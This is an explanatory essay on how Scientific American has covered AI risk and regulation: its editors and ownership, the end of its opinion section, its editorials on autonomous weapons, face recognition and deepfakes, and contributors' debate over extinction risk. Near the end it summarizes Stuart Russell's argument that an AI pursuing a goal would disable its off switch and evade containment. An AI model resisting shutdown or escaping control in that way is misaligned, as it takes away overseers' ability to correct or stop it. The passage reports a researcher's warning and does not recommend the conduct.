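# Scientific American on AI risk and regulation, compared with other magazines

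## The magazine, its editors and who speaks for it

*Scientific American* is a US popular-science magazine and the oldest continuously published magazine in the country. The inventor Rufus Porter founded it in New York in 1845 as a four-page weekly full of news from the Patent Office. It became a monthly in 1921. Both scientists and journalists write for it, and its contributors have included more than 150 Nobel Prize winners. Springer Nature, the academic publisher that owned it at the time, claimed in the press release *Scientific American Announces David M. Ewalt as New Editor-in-Chief* (2025) that the magazine, its website and eight local-language editions together had more than nine million readers.

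Two statements published in 2023 started the press debate over AI risk that the magazine has joined. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the May statement, which made the risk of extinction hard for editors to dismiss.

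The debate is about two kinds of risk. Near-term harms are damage that AI systems already do or could soon do, such as a wrongful arrest after a bad face-recognition match, a biased decision, false information or a medical error. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The labels are slightly misleading, because many people who fear extinction think it could come soon. The two differ in scale and permanence. The March letter included both, listing propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization. The May sentence mentioned only extinction. Some researchers and journalists replied with the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from near-term harms.

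*Scientific American* has published people on both sides of the debate over AI risk and regulation. A sentence that begins "*Scientific American* says" can therefore misrepresent the magazine's position on AI even when the quotation is accurate, depending on who wrote the article and in what capacity.

### Four kinds of text

Scientific American states its own position only in unsigned editorials, which carry the byline "The Editors". In these editorials, the magazine has called for federal oversight of AI and for a ban on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision in each case).

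The editor's letter is a signed column in which the editor in chief introduces an issue. It represents the editor's views and only loosely the magazine's, and it can be personal. In Scientific American's *180 Years of Standing Up for Science*, from the September 2025 issue, a new editor in chief imagined asking his childhood self whether he expected to see his name in the magazine one day. The March 2026 letter, which is about AI, is also an editor's letter, so it should not count as an editorial.

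An opinion article is a signed argument, usually by someone outside the staff, with a notice after the last paragraph. Scientific American's *Science Tells Us the U.S. Is Heading toward a Dictatorship* (2025), for example, ends with a notice that labels it as opinion and analysis and warns that the magazine may not share the author's views. Readers who reach the end will see this clearly, but those who see only the headline under the magazine's name won't, which is probably where much of the confusion starts.

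A senior editor at the magazine wrote that column. The disclaimer still applies to opinion articles by staff, so a staff member's signed argument is not automatically the magazine's position.

Staff and freelance reporters write the news reports and are supposed to keep their own views out of them. Under Scientific American's *Standards and Ethics*, reporters must give the people and companies they criticize a chance to respond, and the magazine does not offer "equal time" to views without overwhelming scientific consensus behind them. The equal-time rule works well for evolution or vaccines but is of very little help to editors on AI and extinction. No such consensus exists there in either direction, so the rule, taken literally, would deny equal time to every view.

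### The editors in chief

Mariette DiChristina became the magazine's acting editor in chief in June 2009, after John Rennie left, and the publisher formally appointed her that December. Yam (2009) described her in *Mariette DiChristina Named Scientific American Editor in Chief* as the eighth person and first woman to hold the post. She left in 2019 to become a dean at Boston University.

The magazine then had no permanent editor in chief for several months. Curtis Brainard, the managing editor, filled in and signed the introductions to the spring 2020 issues. His successor thanked him for this in Scientific American's *Highlights from the July 2020 Issue from a New Editor in Chief* (2020).

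That successor was Laura Helmuth, who had been editing science and health coverage at *The Washington Post*. Springer Nature gave her start date as April 13, 2020, in *Scientific American appoints Laura Helmuth Editor-in-Chief* (2020). In the October 2020 issue, the editors endorsed Joe Biden, the magazine's first presidential endorsement in its 175 years, arguing that Donald Trump rejected scientific evidence, above all in the pandemic. In September 2024 they endorsed Kamala Harris for much the same reason.

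The magazine made the endorsements in its own name, without a disclaimer. They are the best available evidence of how far its editors would go in politics. If its editorials on AI from these years turn out to be cautious, a general reluctance to take political positions can't explain why.

It is less clear whether the editors could do the same today. Under the version of the standards page dated April 8, 2026, staff "should not campaign for or endorse candidates, causes or legislation". This rule may cover only what employees do on their own behalf, or it may also bar unsigned editorials that support a candidate or an AI bill.

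Helmuth's tenure ended over remarks she made in a personal capacity. On election night in November 2024, she called Trump's voters "racist and sexist" and "fucking fascists" on the social network Bluesky, as the science writer John Horgan (2024) recounted in *Scientific American Loses Its Bold Leader*. She apologized and soon afterwards announced that she was leaving. Michigan Public's *'Scientific American' editor resigns after comments about Trump supporters went viral* (2024) put the announcement on a Friday, which would be November 15, but her post announcing it, reproduced by the blog Why Evolution Is True (2024), is time-stamped November 14. She wrote that she had decided to leave, but Jerry Coyne, the evolutionary biologist who runs the blog, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether she had resigned or lost her job.

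More than six months passed before David Ewalt, a former editor in chief of the technology site Gizmodo, started as Scientific American's tenth editor in chief on June 2, 2025. In the release announcing his appointment, he listed artificial intelligence first among a few defining issues of the century. He held the post for about a year. By August 18, 2026, Jeanna Bryner, previously the managing editor, was signing the editor's letter. In that letter, *SciAm is on the move* (2026), she thanked Ewalt and told readers that the magazine had changed hands.

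### How the opinion section ended

*Scientific American*'s opinion section published about 15 pieces a month in early 2025, during the first months of Trump's second term, according to Emmet Fraizer (2026) in *The Fall of "Scientific American"*, an investigation for the progressive magazine *The Nation*. Many of the pieces criticized the administration's attacks on scientific research.

Staff wrote some of the pieces. Dan Vergano, an editor in Washington hired in 2023 to help with opinion articles, found after the election that scientists no longer wanted to write about Trump's policies because they feared for their funding. At management's direction, he began writing columns himself, under the tag "Argonaut", and included what scientists were telling him in private. This is Vergano's own account, as reported in *Scientific American and the Collapse of Science Journalism* (Horgan, 2026).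 Horgan is hardly neutral, since he was on the magazine's staff until 1997 and later wrote more than 500 online columns for it, but he was reporting what Vergano told him on the record.

The columns ranged from measles misinformation to quantum computing. In the last, the one about dictatorship, Vergano used the political scientist Daniel Stockemer's six-step theory of how democracies decay to argue that the United States had gone through the first three steps and was on the edge of the fourth, the dismantling of checks on presidential power. The column dates from May 2025. Vergano wrote in it "It's now May" and cited events and research from that month, and Fraizer and Horgan also give May. Some accounts mistakenly date it to March, perhaps because the photograph at the top shows Trump addressing Congress on March 4.

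After it appeared, management told the opinion department to pause new articles until the next editor in chief arrived. One staff member called the order "unprecedented", according to Fraizer. Vergano instead remembers that management stopped columns by staff and "greatly ratcheted down" those by outsiders. The two accounts may describe different moments in the same events. In both, the order came from management, at a time when the magazine had no permanent editor in chief to resist it or take responsibility for it.

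The pause was already weeks old when the news site Axios reported, on June 25, 2025, that the government had canceled its subscriptions to Springer Nature's publications, with up to $25 million in federal contracts at stake. Officials later reversed most of the cuts. The reported cancellations can't have caused the pause, though fear of similar political action could have. They do help to explain why the pause never ended.

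Management moved the opinion editors to other jobs, and by March 2026 the opinion section seemed to be gone for good. That month Ewalt met about two dozen of the editorial staff to talk about political coverage, in a meeting that Fraizer reported from a recording. Ewalt denied that the magazine was giving in to the administration, and asked staff to raise a hand if they had ever heard him say not to cover a political story. Two people raised a hand. He confirmed a rumor that he had told editors the previous summer to keep "Trump" out of headlines, because executives at the parent company, Springer Nature, kept looking at the website and panicking. He called the company "lily-livered and weak-kneed and cowardly". He also told his staff that even their news stories were sometimes too slanted: "I'm saying I don't want to hear your opinion."

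Ewalt thought that his employer was afraid of the White House. Separately, and apparently on journalistic grounds, he thought that hard reporting was more effective than opinion. A critic of the closure can accept that this second view was sincere and still note that it was convenient.

Outside writers had used the magazine's opinion articles to argue about the risk of extinction from AI. After the magazine stopped, or nearly stopped, publishing those articles, most of its coverage of AI came from its reporters and the editor's letter.

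### The sale and the quarrel over it

On April 13, 2026, a month after the meeting, the staff asked Springer Nature to recognize a union under the Writers Guild of America East. The unit had about 40 members. The staff listed editorial independence among the issues they wanted to settle, along with pay, workload and job security, in a letter that the guild printed in *Scientific American Unionizes with WGA East, Demands Voluntary Recognition* (2026).

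On June 23 the staff learned that Springer Nature was selling the magazine to LabX Media Group, which also owns *Discover* and *The Scientist*. Fifteen people lost their jobs, including Vergano. Three days later the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, counted the ballots. The case file, NLRB's *Scientific American, a wholly owned subsidiary of Springer Nature* (2026), records 31 votes for the union and 1 against, out of 35 eligible voters. The agency certified the union on July 8. The employer had already asked for a review, and the case stayed open.

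Members of the magazine's union called the sale "blatant union-busting" in the Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE-Scientific American Union Statement on Springer Nature's Sale and Layoffs* (2026). They said they had reason to believe Springer Nature sold the magazine because it feared the Trump administration would retaliate for their reporting on the crisis in American science. They also said the company had repeatedly tried to "quash or tone down" sound stories. A week later, the guild said in *Scientific American Union Holds Rally After Layoffs and Springer Nature's Sale* (2026) that the remaining employees had taken pay cuts of up to 30 percent.

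Springer Nature gave commercial reasons for selling *Scientific American*. In *Springer Nature to divest its consumer media businesses* (2026), the company said that it wanted to concentrate on publishing for research, health and education, and that the magazine would do better with an owner who knew consumer media. It also announced the sale of the magazine's German sister title, *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, to a different buyer. The two magazines had brought in about €25 million in 2025, and the company expected its profits to rise slightly without them. Kimberly Lau, the president of *Scientific American*, had acknowledged that the magazine was losing a lot of money.

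The union's charge of interference is well supported. Ewalt confirmed part of it on tape, and Vergano confirmed it under his own name. The union's explanation of the sale is weaker. A union drive in New York gives no obvious reason to sell a magazine in Germany, and the ten weeks since the staff went public would be a short time to arrange a sale to two buyers. The layoffs look worse for the company. By the union's figures, nearly a third of the unit lost their jobs, compared with 60 percent of its organizing committee, though the committee may have been small enough for the difference to be chance.

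A third explanation is the magazine's politics. Coyne had complained for years that it pushed a progressive ideology at the expense of science. His main example, in a May 2024 post on Why Evolution Is True, was an article that accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of racism. After the sale, he posted a quotation there from Leslie Eastman of the conservative site Legal Insurrection, who argued that the magazine had lost its credibility, and therefore its readers, by endorsing candidates and adopting contested social terms.

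Whether this complaint about the content is fair is a matter of judgment, but the endorsements show that the critics were right to see politics in the magazine. The complaint is less convincing as an explanation of the magazine's decline, because the circulation figures in Coyne's post fall by about half between the mid-2000s and 2020, before Helmuth had done much at the magazine. Coyne got those figures from chatbots, so they may be unreliable. He also blames declining interest in magazines and in popular science generally.

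Vergano answers such critics that the magazine has always had a political edge, and that people called it un-American in the McCarthy era. He has a point, since in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped an issue over an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and had 3,000 copies burned. Vergano himself feared that LabX would fill the magazine with sponsored content. A few weeks after the sale, he told Horgan that it was still covering science policy, and called that "a good thing for the magazine".

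## What the magazine has said about AI in its own name

Scientific American's editors first asked for limits on AI in about 2010, out of concern about armed robots. They have since published unsigned editorials on face recognition, federal oversight, electricity use and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI). They may have published others, especially before 2024. In these editorials they don't say whether AI could cause human extinction, and they don't make the distraction argument.

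### The ban on autonomous weapons

Scientific American published *Terminate the Terminators*, an unsigned article about robots and the laws of war, when US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan already had thousands of uncrewed machines. The editors asked who was to blame when a drone's missile hit the wrong target: the commander in the field, the pilot at a base near Las Vegas, or an engineer who had made a programming error. They accepted that remote-controlled weapons would remain in use, but wanted a ban on machines that choose for themselves whom to shoot. They thought the International Committee of the Red Cross should lead the work toward that ban.

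They presented the ban as being in America's own interest. Robots are a cheap way to offset conventional military strength, so they help weaker opponents, and the US should negotiate limits while it is ahead. Events have been kind to the first half of this argument. In 2019 an attack with 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, which Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed, halved Saudi Arabia's output of crude oil. (Those drones were probably following fixed coordinates and not choosing targets.)

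Scientific American's editors returned to the subject in March 2019, while Mariette DiChristina was editor in chief. In *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, they asked for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons, like the bans on chemical and biological weapons, before militaries added them to their arsenals. Under their proposal, defensive systems that fire automatically at an incoming warhead would stay legal.

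The magazine's editors wrote that AI could not be trusted to tell a civilian from a combatant, because it could not work out people's intentions or apply past experience in the chaos of war. They said it would be unclear whether a robot's owner or its maker was responsible for a wrongful killing. They also said small armed drones would be cheap enough for terrorists. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had suggested that one person could use "antipersonnel micro robots" to kill many thousands of people.

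The editorial's argument about telling civilians from combatants depends on the state of the technology, as the editors acknowledged by writing of "existing AI". If AI has improved enormously since 2019, that argument is weaker, but the one about mass killing is stronger, because better AI makes swarms more dangerous. Better AI doesn't settle who is responsible for a killing.

The swarm argument has a gap, though, because treaties bind governments and the editors were partly afraid of terrorists with 3D printers. A ban might still help by keeping arms companies from mass-producing such weapons, but the editors didn't explain how it would stop anyone else.

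The editors also reported arguments against a ban. Military planners hoped for more precise attacks, fewer troops and fewer casualties. The US government said its policy already kept military personnel in control and that early regulation could hold back important AI research. The editors doubted that attacks would be more precise, and they answered the concern about research by saying the ban would be narrow.

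The forum for negotiating a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding weapons. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 but had not started drafting anything, because the US, Russia and a few others objected. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, was therefore considering a treaty among willing countries only, as other campaigners had done for land mines and cluster munitions. The editors liked the idea because it would stigmatize the weapons. It is a real option, but neither the US nor Russia ever joined those two treaties, and both are among the countries whose robots worried the editors.

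The magazine's contributors have mostly agreed with its editors about autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an invited essay from August 2015, came from within the campaign to ban these weapons. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, which made the full case in the February 2020 issue, was written by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who helped found the campaign.

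Sharkey added an argument that the editors had not used. Each army has to keep its combat software secret, so nobody can predict how two sides' machines will interact. He cited two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs kept reacting to each other in 2011 until a $50 book about flies cost more than $23 million. Nobody had intended this or noticed it for days. He imagined the same thing happening in 2040 between Russian and NATO weapons, with cities in ruins before any commander understood why. This danger comes from speed and secrecy, so it would remain even if every machine identified its targets perfectly.

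The campaign has grown faster than the talks have progressed. It had 54 member organizations in 2015, 89 at the time of the 2019 editorial and 130 a year later. Sharkey counted 30 countries that wanted an outright ban in 2020, and most others wanted rules to keep humans responsible for attacks. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked governments for specific prohibitions.

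A reporter who covers the UN for a Japanese media organization wrote Scientific American's opinion article *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* after attending a conference on the weapons in Vienna in April 2024. The article calls progress "decidedly lethargic" and describes a US declaration on responsible military AI that China, Russia, Iran and India had not signed. There were also reports of fully autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine. If those reports were right, it was already too late for the preemptive ban the editors had wanted.

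### Face recognition, and the case against a single regulator

In the United States, the editors have called for federal rules. In 2020 they published *Facial-Recognition Technology Needs More Regulation*. Police in London were scanning crowds for wanted people with a system that labeled suspects accurately only 19 percent of the time, according to an independent review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested nearly 200 systems and found that most misidentified Black and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

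Even a system that recognized everyone correctly would not have satisfied the editors, because a government could use it to follow everyone, as China was doing to its Uighur minority. They asked for a federal task force to review the hundreds of existing programs, high standards of accuracy and fairness, and a human check before anyone acted on a match. They also wanted privacy rules that limit surveillance in general, since programs that identify people by their gait or heartbeat were on the way. These demands are the most exact in any of the AI editorials, and a legislator could have started drafting from them.

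Scientific American's *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone* is broader and vaguer. It went out under the byline "The Editors" in the magazine's newsletter of September 5, 2023, when Laura Helmuth was editor in chief. The editors recommended that all US agencies quickly agree on joint rules for AI safety, and that each agency add rules for the industries it already oversees. They sorted the problems under several headings:

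- Copyright: companies train AI on the work of artists, writers and programmers without paying or crediting them, and need not tell anyone what they used.
- Safety: even developers don't quite know how their products reach decisions, so a patient can ask a doctor to explain a wrong diagnosis but can't ask the AI.
- Fairness: people who lose a loan or a job to automated screening have no one to appeal to.
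- Efficacy: companies test their products under controlled conditions that leave out much of the real world.
- Ethics: it is unclear who answers for false statements and libelous images, and who owns the information that people type into a chatbot.

These are all near-term harms. The editors did mention people who warned of something larger. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress that AI could be inherently dangerous, and Geoffrey Hinton, who laid much of the groundwork for modern machine learning, was "also scared". The editors also mentioned the call for a moratorium and compared it with the pause that biologists put on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, which is a friendly comparison. But in their account the moratorium was to last "while all these issues get sorted out", meaning the issues on their own list. The open letter had also expressed a fear of losing control of civilization,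 but the editors left that out.

The one-sentence statement on extinction was already three months old, so timing can't explain the omission. The editors didn't dismiss the fear either. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had argued in an opinion article in the magazine that summer that the fear was a distraction, but the editors didn't adopt that argument.

They argue that AI has too many different uses for a single regulator, including chatbots, drug discovery and self-driving cars. This argument works well for products that belong to an industry, because officials who know about drug trials or car crashes are better placed to judge a drug or a car than a new AI agency would be.

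Purely industry-by-industry regulation works less well for a general model that one company trains and thousands of others build on. Several of the faults on the editors' list, such as secret training data, unpaid copying and unexplained decisions, begin at the company that trains the model. Hospital and bank regulators would each have to investigate the same model, or hope that the other had. It also isn't obvious that any of these regulators would be responsible for preventing a model from escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. So in practice the plan leaves out existential risk, whether or not the editors meant it to.

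The joint rules were presumably meant to fill this gap, but the editors didn't say who would enforce them. Lina Khan had suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which she led, could oversee the safety of AI for consumers, and the editors replied that this was not enough. They showed only that one agency can't do the whole job, which doesn't rule out having one agency for general models and leaving drugs and cars to the existing ones.

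An agency with expertise in an industry can still leave gaps in its rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already overseeing medical AI in January 2022, when two outside contributors, Shah and El-Sayed, criticized its rules in *Medical Algorithms Need Better Regulation*. They wrote that the agency had not made clear which programs that advise doctors were exempt from its review, or which should go through a quicker route for devices similar to ones already on sale.

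### What became of federal oversight

The editors soon got some of what they wanted when President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Ben Guarino, a former technology editor at the magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) that the order set policies for the government's own use of AI and required companies to keep the Department of Commerce informed about the development of their most powerful systems. The reporting rule applied to the models themselves, whatever industry used them, which the editorial's plan had handled worst.

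Scientific American's editors later cited the order as a reason to vote for Kamala Harris. They had not mentioned AI when they endorsed Biden in 2020, but in *Vote for Kamala Harris to Support Science, Health and the Environment*, from September 2024, they gave it most of a short paragraph on technology. They praised the order, predicted that a new Trump administration would quickly undo it, and complained that nobody could know how AI programs were developed or tested, or "whether they even work".

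The editors also overstated what the order did, claiming that it required AI products to be safe for consumers and national security. Guarino described something much more modest, and he pointed out that no state or federal safety law yet covered the most powerful AI. The editors' prediction was right, however. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of taking office. Any president can revoke an executive order, and the editors later demanded laws.

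### Electricity, deepfakes and personal data

Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient*, from the April 2025 issue, is an exception because it didn't call for a law. US data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in the mid-2010s and 176 in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected them to use between 325 and 580 by 2028, or 6 to 12 percent of US electricity. (The editors called this a share of all US energy, but the figures only fit electricity.) The editors feared that this demand would slow the move away from fossil fuels and raise everyone's bills.

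They proposed that "we" push technology companies to make big gains in efficiency. They then admitted that this might not work, because making something cheaper to run can lead people to use more of it. The admission is honest, but it removes much of the case for the headline, and they offered no alternative.

*Scientific American*'s December 2025 editorial, *To Solve the Deepfake Problem, People Need the Rights to Their Own Image*, is far more definite. It is about a federal right to one's own face and voice, modeled on a law the Danish government had proposed. The print version has a plainer headline, *Copyright Laws Can Stop Deepfakes*.

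The editors' best evidence is an experiment on the social network X. Researchers posted 50 nude deepfakes, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as nudity without consent. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright and left all the others up. The experiment was small and covered one platform, but a result that lopsided is very unlikely to be chance. The result supports the editors' view that companies "will not police themselves" until they face greater consequences for doing nothing.

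It is weaker evidence for the particular law the editors wanted. Congress had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that year, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The new right would mainly add the power to sue for damages and protection against other kinds of fakes, such as the video of an invented Harris speech that Elon Musk reposted before the 2024 election. Musk called that video parody. The editors wanted it to be illegal for people to use someone's image "to their own ends" without permission, and they discussed no exception for satire or news. Deciding on such exceptions is probably the hardest part of the problem in the US, where X was already challenging Minnesota's deepfake law in court.

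*Science Carries On. Here Are Our Top Topics for 2026*, in Scientific American's January 2026 issue, listed the subjects the editors would be watching that year. Under AI and technology, they wrote only about privacy. They urged both parties to pass the American Privacy Rights Act or a similar law, with strong enforcement and a right for people to see, correct and delete their data. They wanted one federal law because state laws made a confusing patchwork, a complaint they had also made about local bans on face recognition.

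The January article uses "existential threat" to describe what AI is doing to writers' livelihoods. Harris had used "existential" in a similarly broad sense at a 2023 AI safety summit, where she described deepfakes and disinformation as existential for the people they target.

The editors are willing to write about frightening subjects. Scientific American published some two dozen articles by "The Editors" between about the end of 2023 and January 2026. Two were mainly about AI, the same number as were about cars. In another, they opposed new nuclear weapons, partly because missiles in silos "needlessly risk catastrophe". They also wrote that deepfakes threaten "civilizational stability" and that AI companies could "aid in the destruction of our planet" through their use of energy. They have thus considered AI doing enormous damage through weapons, lies or carbon emissions, but have mentioned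 it doing so by escaping human control only in a passing line of the 2019 editorial about robot weapons, in which AI "runs amok". They have never explained why. A possible reason is that scientists agree about what missiles and carbon dioxide can do but disagree about whether AI could do such damage by escaping human control.

The January article may have been the editors' last editorial, since Scientific American's opinion page had nothing newer from them as of about August 2026. Editorials had continued to appear for more than half a year after the pause on opinion articles began.

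### The letter that an AI assembled

That left the editor's letter. David Ewalt began the one for March 2026, *The ghost in the machine*, by saying that an AI had written it. He had talked through his points, and the AI had transcribed them and arranged them into a column. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," he told readers. After finishing the draft, the AI offered to add a statistic about researchers' use of AI, and he accepted.

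Ewalt compared the AI to an intern who drafts a letter from the boss's instructions. He likened the alarm about AI to the early belief that searching the web was cheating. He said he would be livid if a reporter filed a story that a bot had written without any reporting or original thought, but he argued that "we must embrace these tools so we can control them". He used "control" to mean deciding together which uses of AI in creative work are acceptable. He wasn't writing about government rules or whether people can control AI systems more capable than they are, so quoting the sentence on its own as the magazine's view of AI risk would be misleading.

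The argument is also incomplete. Using a tool can teach people where it fails, which helps them set limits, but widespread use also makes limits harder to impose because people come to depend on the tool. The editors themselves complained that deepfake technology had spread while companies' voluntary policies failed.

Scientific American's *Readers respond to the March 2026 issue* includes letters from several readers who were unconvinced. One asked whether Ewalt would have learned to organize his thoughts if he had owned such a tool when he was young. Another objected to the water and electricity that AI uses. Others found mistakes in Ewalt's letter. It described AI as improving at a "logarithmic pace", which means fast at first and then more and more slowly, roughly the opposite of what Ewalt must have intended. The "major 2025 study" that the AI had supplied was a report by the publisher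 Wiley, with no named author and no peer review.

Ewalt replied that he had deliberately published the text as the AI wrote it, because the letter was about what AI can do. That is a fair way to run an experiment, but while he had told readers of the March issue that an AI assembled the letter, he hadn't told them he was leaving its errors in.

The magazine's rules on AI are much more cautious than the letter. Scientific American's standards page, as of April 8, 2026, says that people make its articles, artwork, videos and podcasts, and that the magazine will not use technology to replace writers or editors. Staff may use AI for research, ideas, transcription and production, and to translate articles, make audio versions and briefly summarize what people have written. They may publish text or images from generative AI only with "a clear editorial reason", such as in an article about generative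 AI, and must label them. Freelancers may not submit AI-written pitches or drafts, and the magazine may retract their work if they do.

Ewalt's letter fits the exception, since it was about AI and its first sentence disclosed its origin. But it fits badly with another rule on the same page, which makes the editorial staff responsible for the accuracy of everything they publish. The page gives only the date of its last revision, so these rules may be older than the letter and not a reaction to it. They also defer to the AI policies of Springer Nature, which no longer owns the magazine.

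Jeanna Bryner, Ewalt's successor, has a different emphasis. The subscription appeal she signed on the magazine's website begins, "Great science journalism requires human expertise, time, effort and creativity." The appeal is an advertisement, not a policy, and now appears directly below Ewalt's letter.

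## What its contributors and reporters have said about extinction

Contributors to *Scientific American* have been much more willing than its editors to say whether AI could cause human extinction, and their answers range from "fantasy" to near certainty. Most of these articles carry a notice that the views may not be the magazine's. Two older articles, one by Stuart Russell and one by Michael Shermer, appear online without the notice, but they can't both represent the magazine's position, because Russell took the danger seriously and Shermer didn't.

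### The case for near-term harms

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* is Scientific American's fullest version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already causes. The magazine published it online in August 2023 and in print in February 2024, where the headline was *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

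Many of their examples overlap with the editors': wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They say much more than the editors do about work. AI companies take artists' and writers' work without paying for it. They hire gig workers for the repetitive and often traumatic job of labeling disturbing material so that their systems learn not to produce it. Employers lay people off, then hire them back at lower pay to correct the software's mistakes. Bender and Hanna also compare machine-written text to a spill. The more of it there is, the harder it is to find a reliable source, and to trust one after finding it.

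They accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to steer regulators toward imaginary dangers, and of supporting it with "junk science" that nobody else can reproduce. One of their examples is a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another is OpenAI's claim that its systems can solve problems that weren't in their training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI wouldn't describe the data.

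The complaint about secrecy is fair, but testing a model on problems written after its training ended gets around it. Mathematics olympiads need new problems every year. In 2025 Béchard, then the magazine's senior writer for technology, covered an experimental OpenAI model that had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bender and Hanna's claim that language models can't reason has not held up, but most of the harms they list don't depend on that claim. A face-recognition program, for example, can get the wrong person arrested without being able to reason.

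Bender and Hanna want policymakers to rely on independent scholarship, including social science, and to look at what happens when officials hand decisions to automated systems. They fear that automating these decisions takes power from the poor and intensifies the policing of Black and Indigenous families. They don't propose a particular law. The magazine's 2020 editorial on face recognition would be more useful to someone drafting one.

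*AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, another article from 2023, uses "existential" to describe the gradual loss of abilities that people consider part of being human, rather than extinction. Scientific American reprinted it from the website The Conversation, and it is by a researcher at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston. The researcher argues that people who let software decide whom to hire or what to watch get less practice at judging, that recommendation systems leave less room for lucky accidents, and that students who don't write essays may not learn to think critically. The essay offers little evidence that any of this is happening, but the mechanism is plausible and requires no advance in AI.

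Its dismissal of extinction is weaker. The essay compares AI with COVID-19, which had killed almost seven million people, and with the atomic bombs that killed more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and concludes that AI is nowhere near as dangerous. But this compares the record of one technology with the possible future of another, and by the same test nuclear weapons would have seemed harmless in 1944.

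### Whether talk of extinction distracts

All of these writers assume that fear of extinction takes away attention needed for near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this causal claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites Bender and Hanna's article as a source of the argument.

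They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

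The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of which headlines they had read.

One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small, not statistically significant, and in the opposite direction. Judging by its p-value, the margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large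 as the earlier one is unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of one danger crowds out fear of another in ordinary readers, minutes after they see headlines. Apparently it doesn't. But a survey participant can easily rate both dangers highly, while a legislature has limited time in session and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes. Bender and Hanna were mostly worried about regulators, and the experiments included no regulators, grant makers or editors. They also couldn't measure the effect of years of such headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

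In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, from 2023, a member of Congress worries about biased lending and teenagers' mental health, and also about AI-designed pathogens and automated nuclear launches. The lawmaker was sponsoring bills on children's privacy, on unfair algorithms and on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons. This is only one politician, but concern about catastrophe had apparently not distracted them from present harms.

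A larger test of Bender and Hanna's argument may have started in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described extinction as suddenly a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and the public. If bills on bias and deepfakes now stall while Congress debates extinction, their case will be much stronger than it was in 2023.

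The charge that AI companies spread fear of extinction for their own benefit is still popular. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the fear a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies gain from seeming powerful, but that motive explains a press release better than it explains an employee who resigns to accuse his employer. It also doesn't settle whether the fear is correct.

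### The case for taking extinction seriously

Scientific American's best argument for concern is also one of its oldest, Stuart Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016). Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist, and the magazine's editors later borrowed his warning about "antipersonnel micro robots". In the article, he called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" and worried instead about a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people want.

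Such a machine would try to survive even without a survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Russell doubted that people could lock a superintelligent machine away from the world, since nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans.

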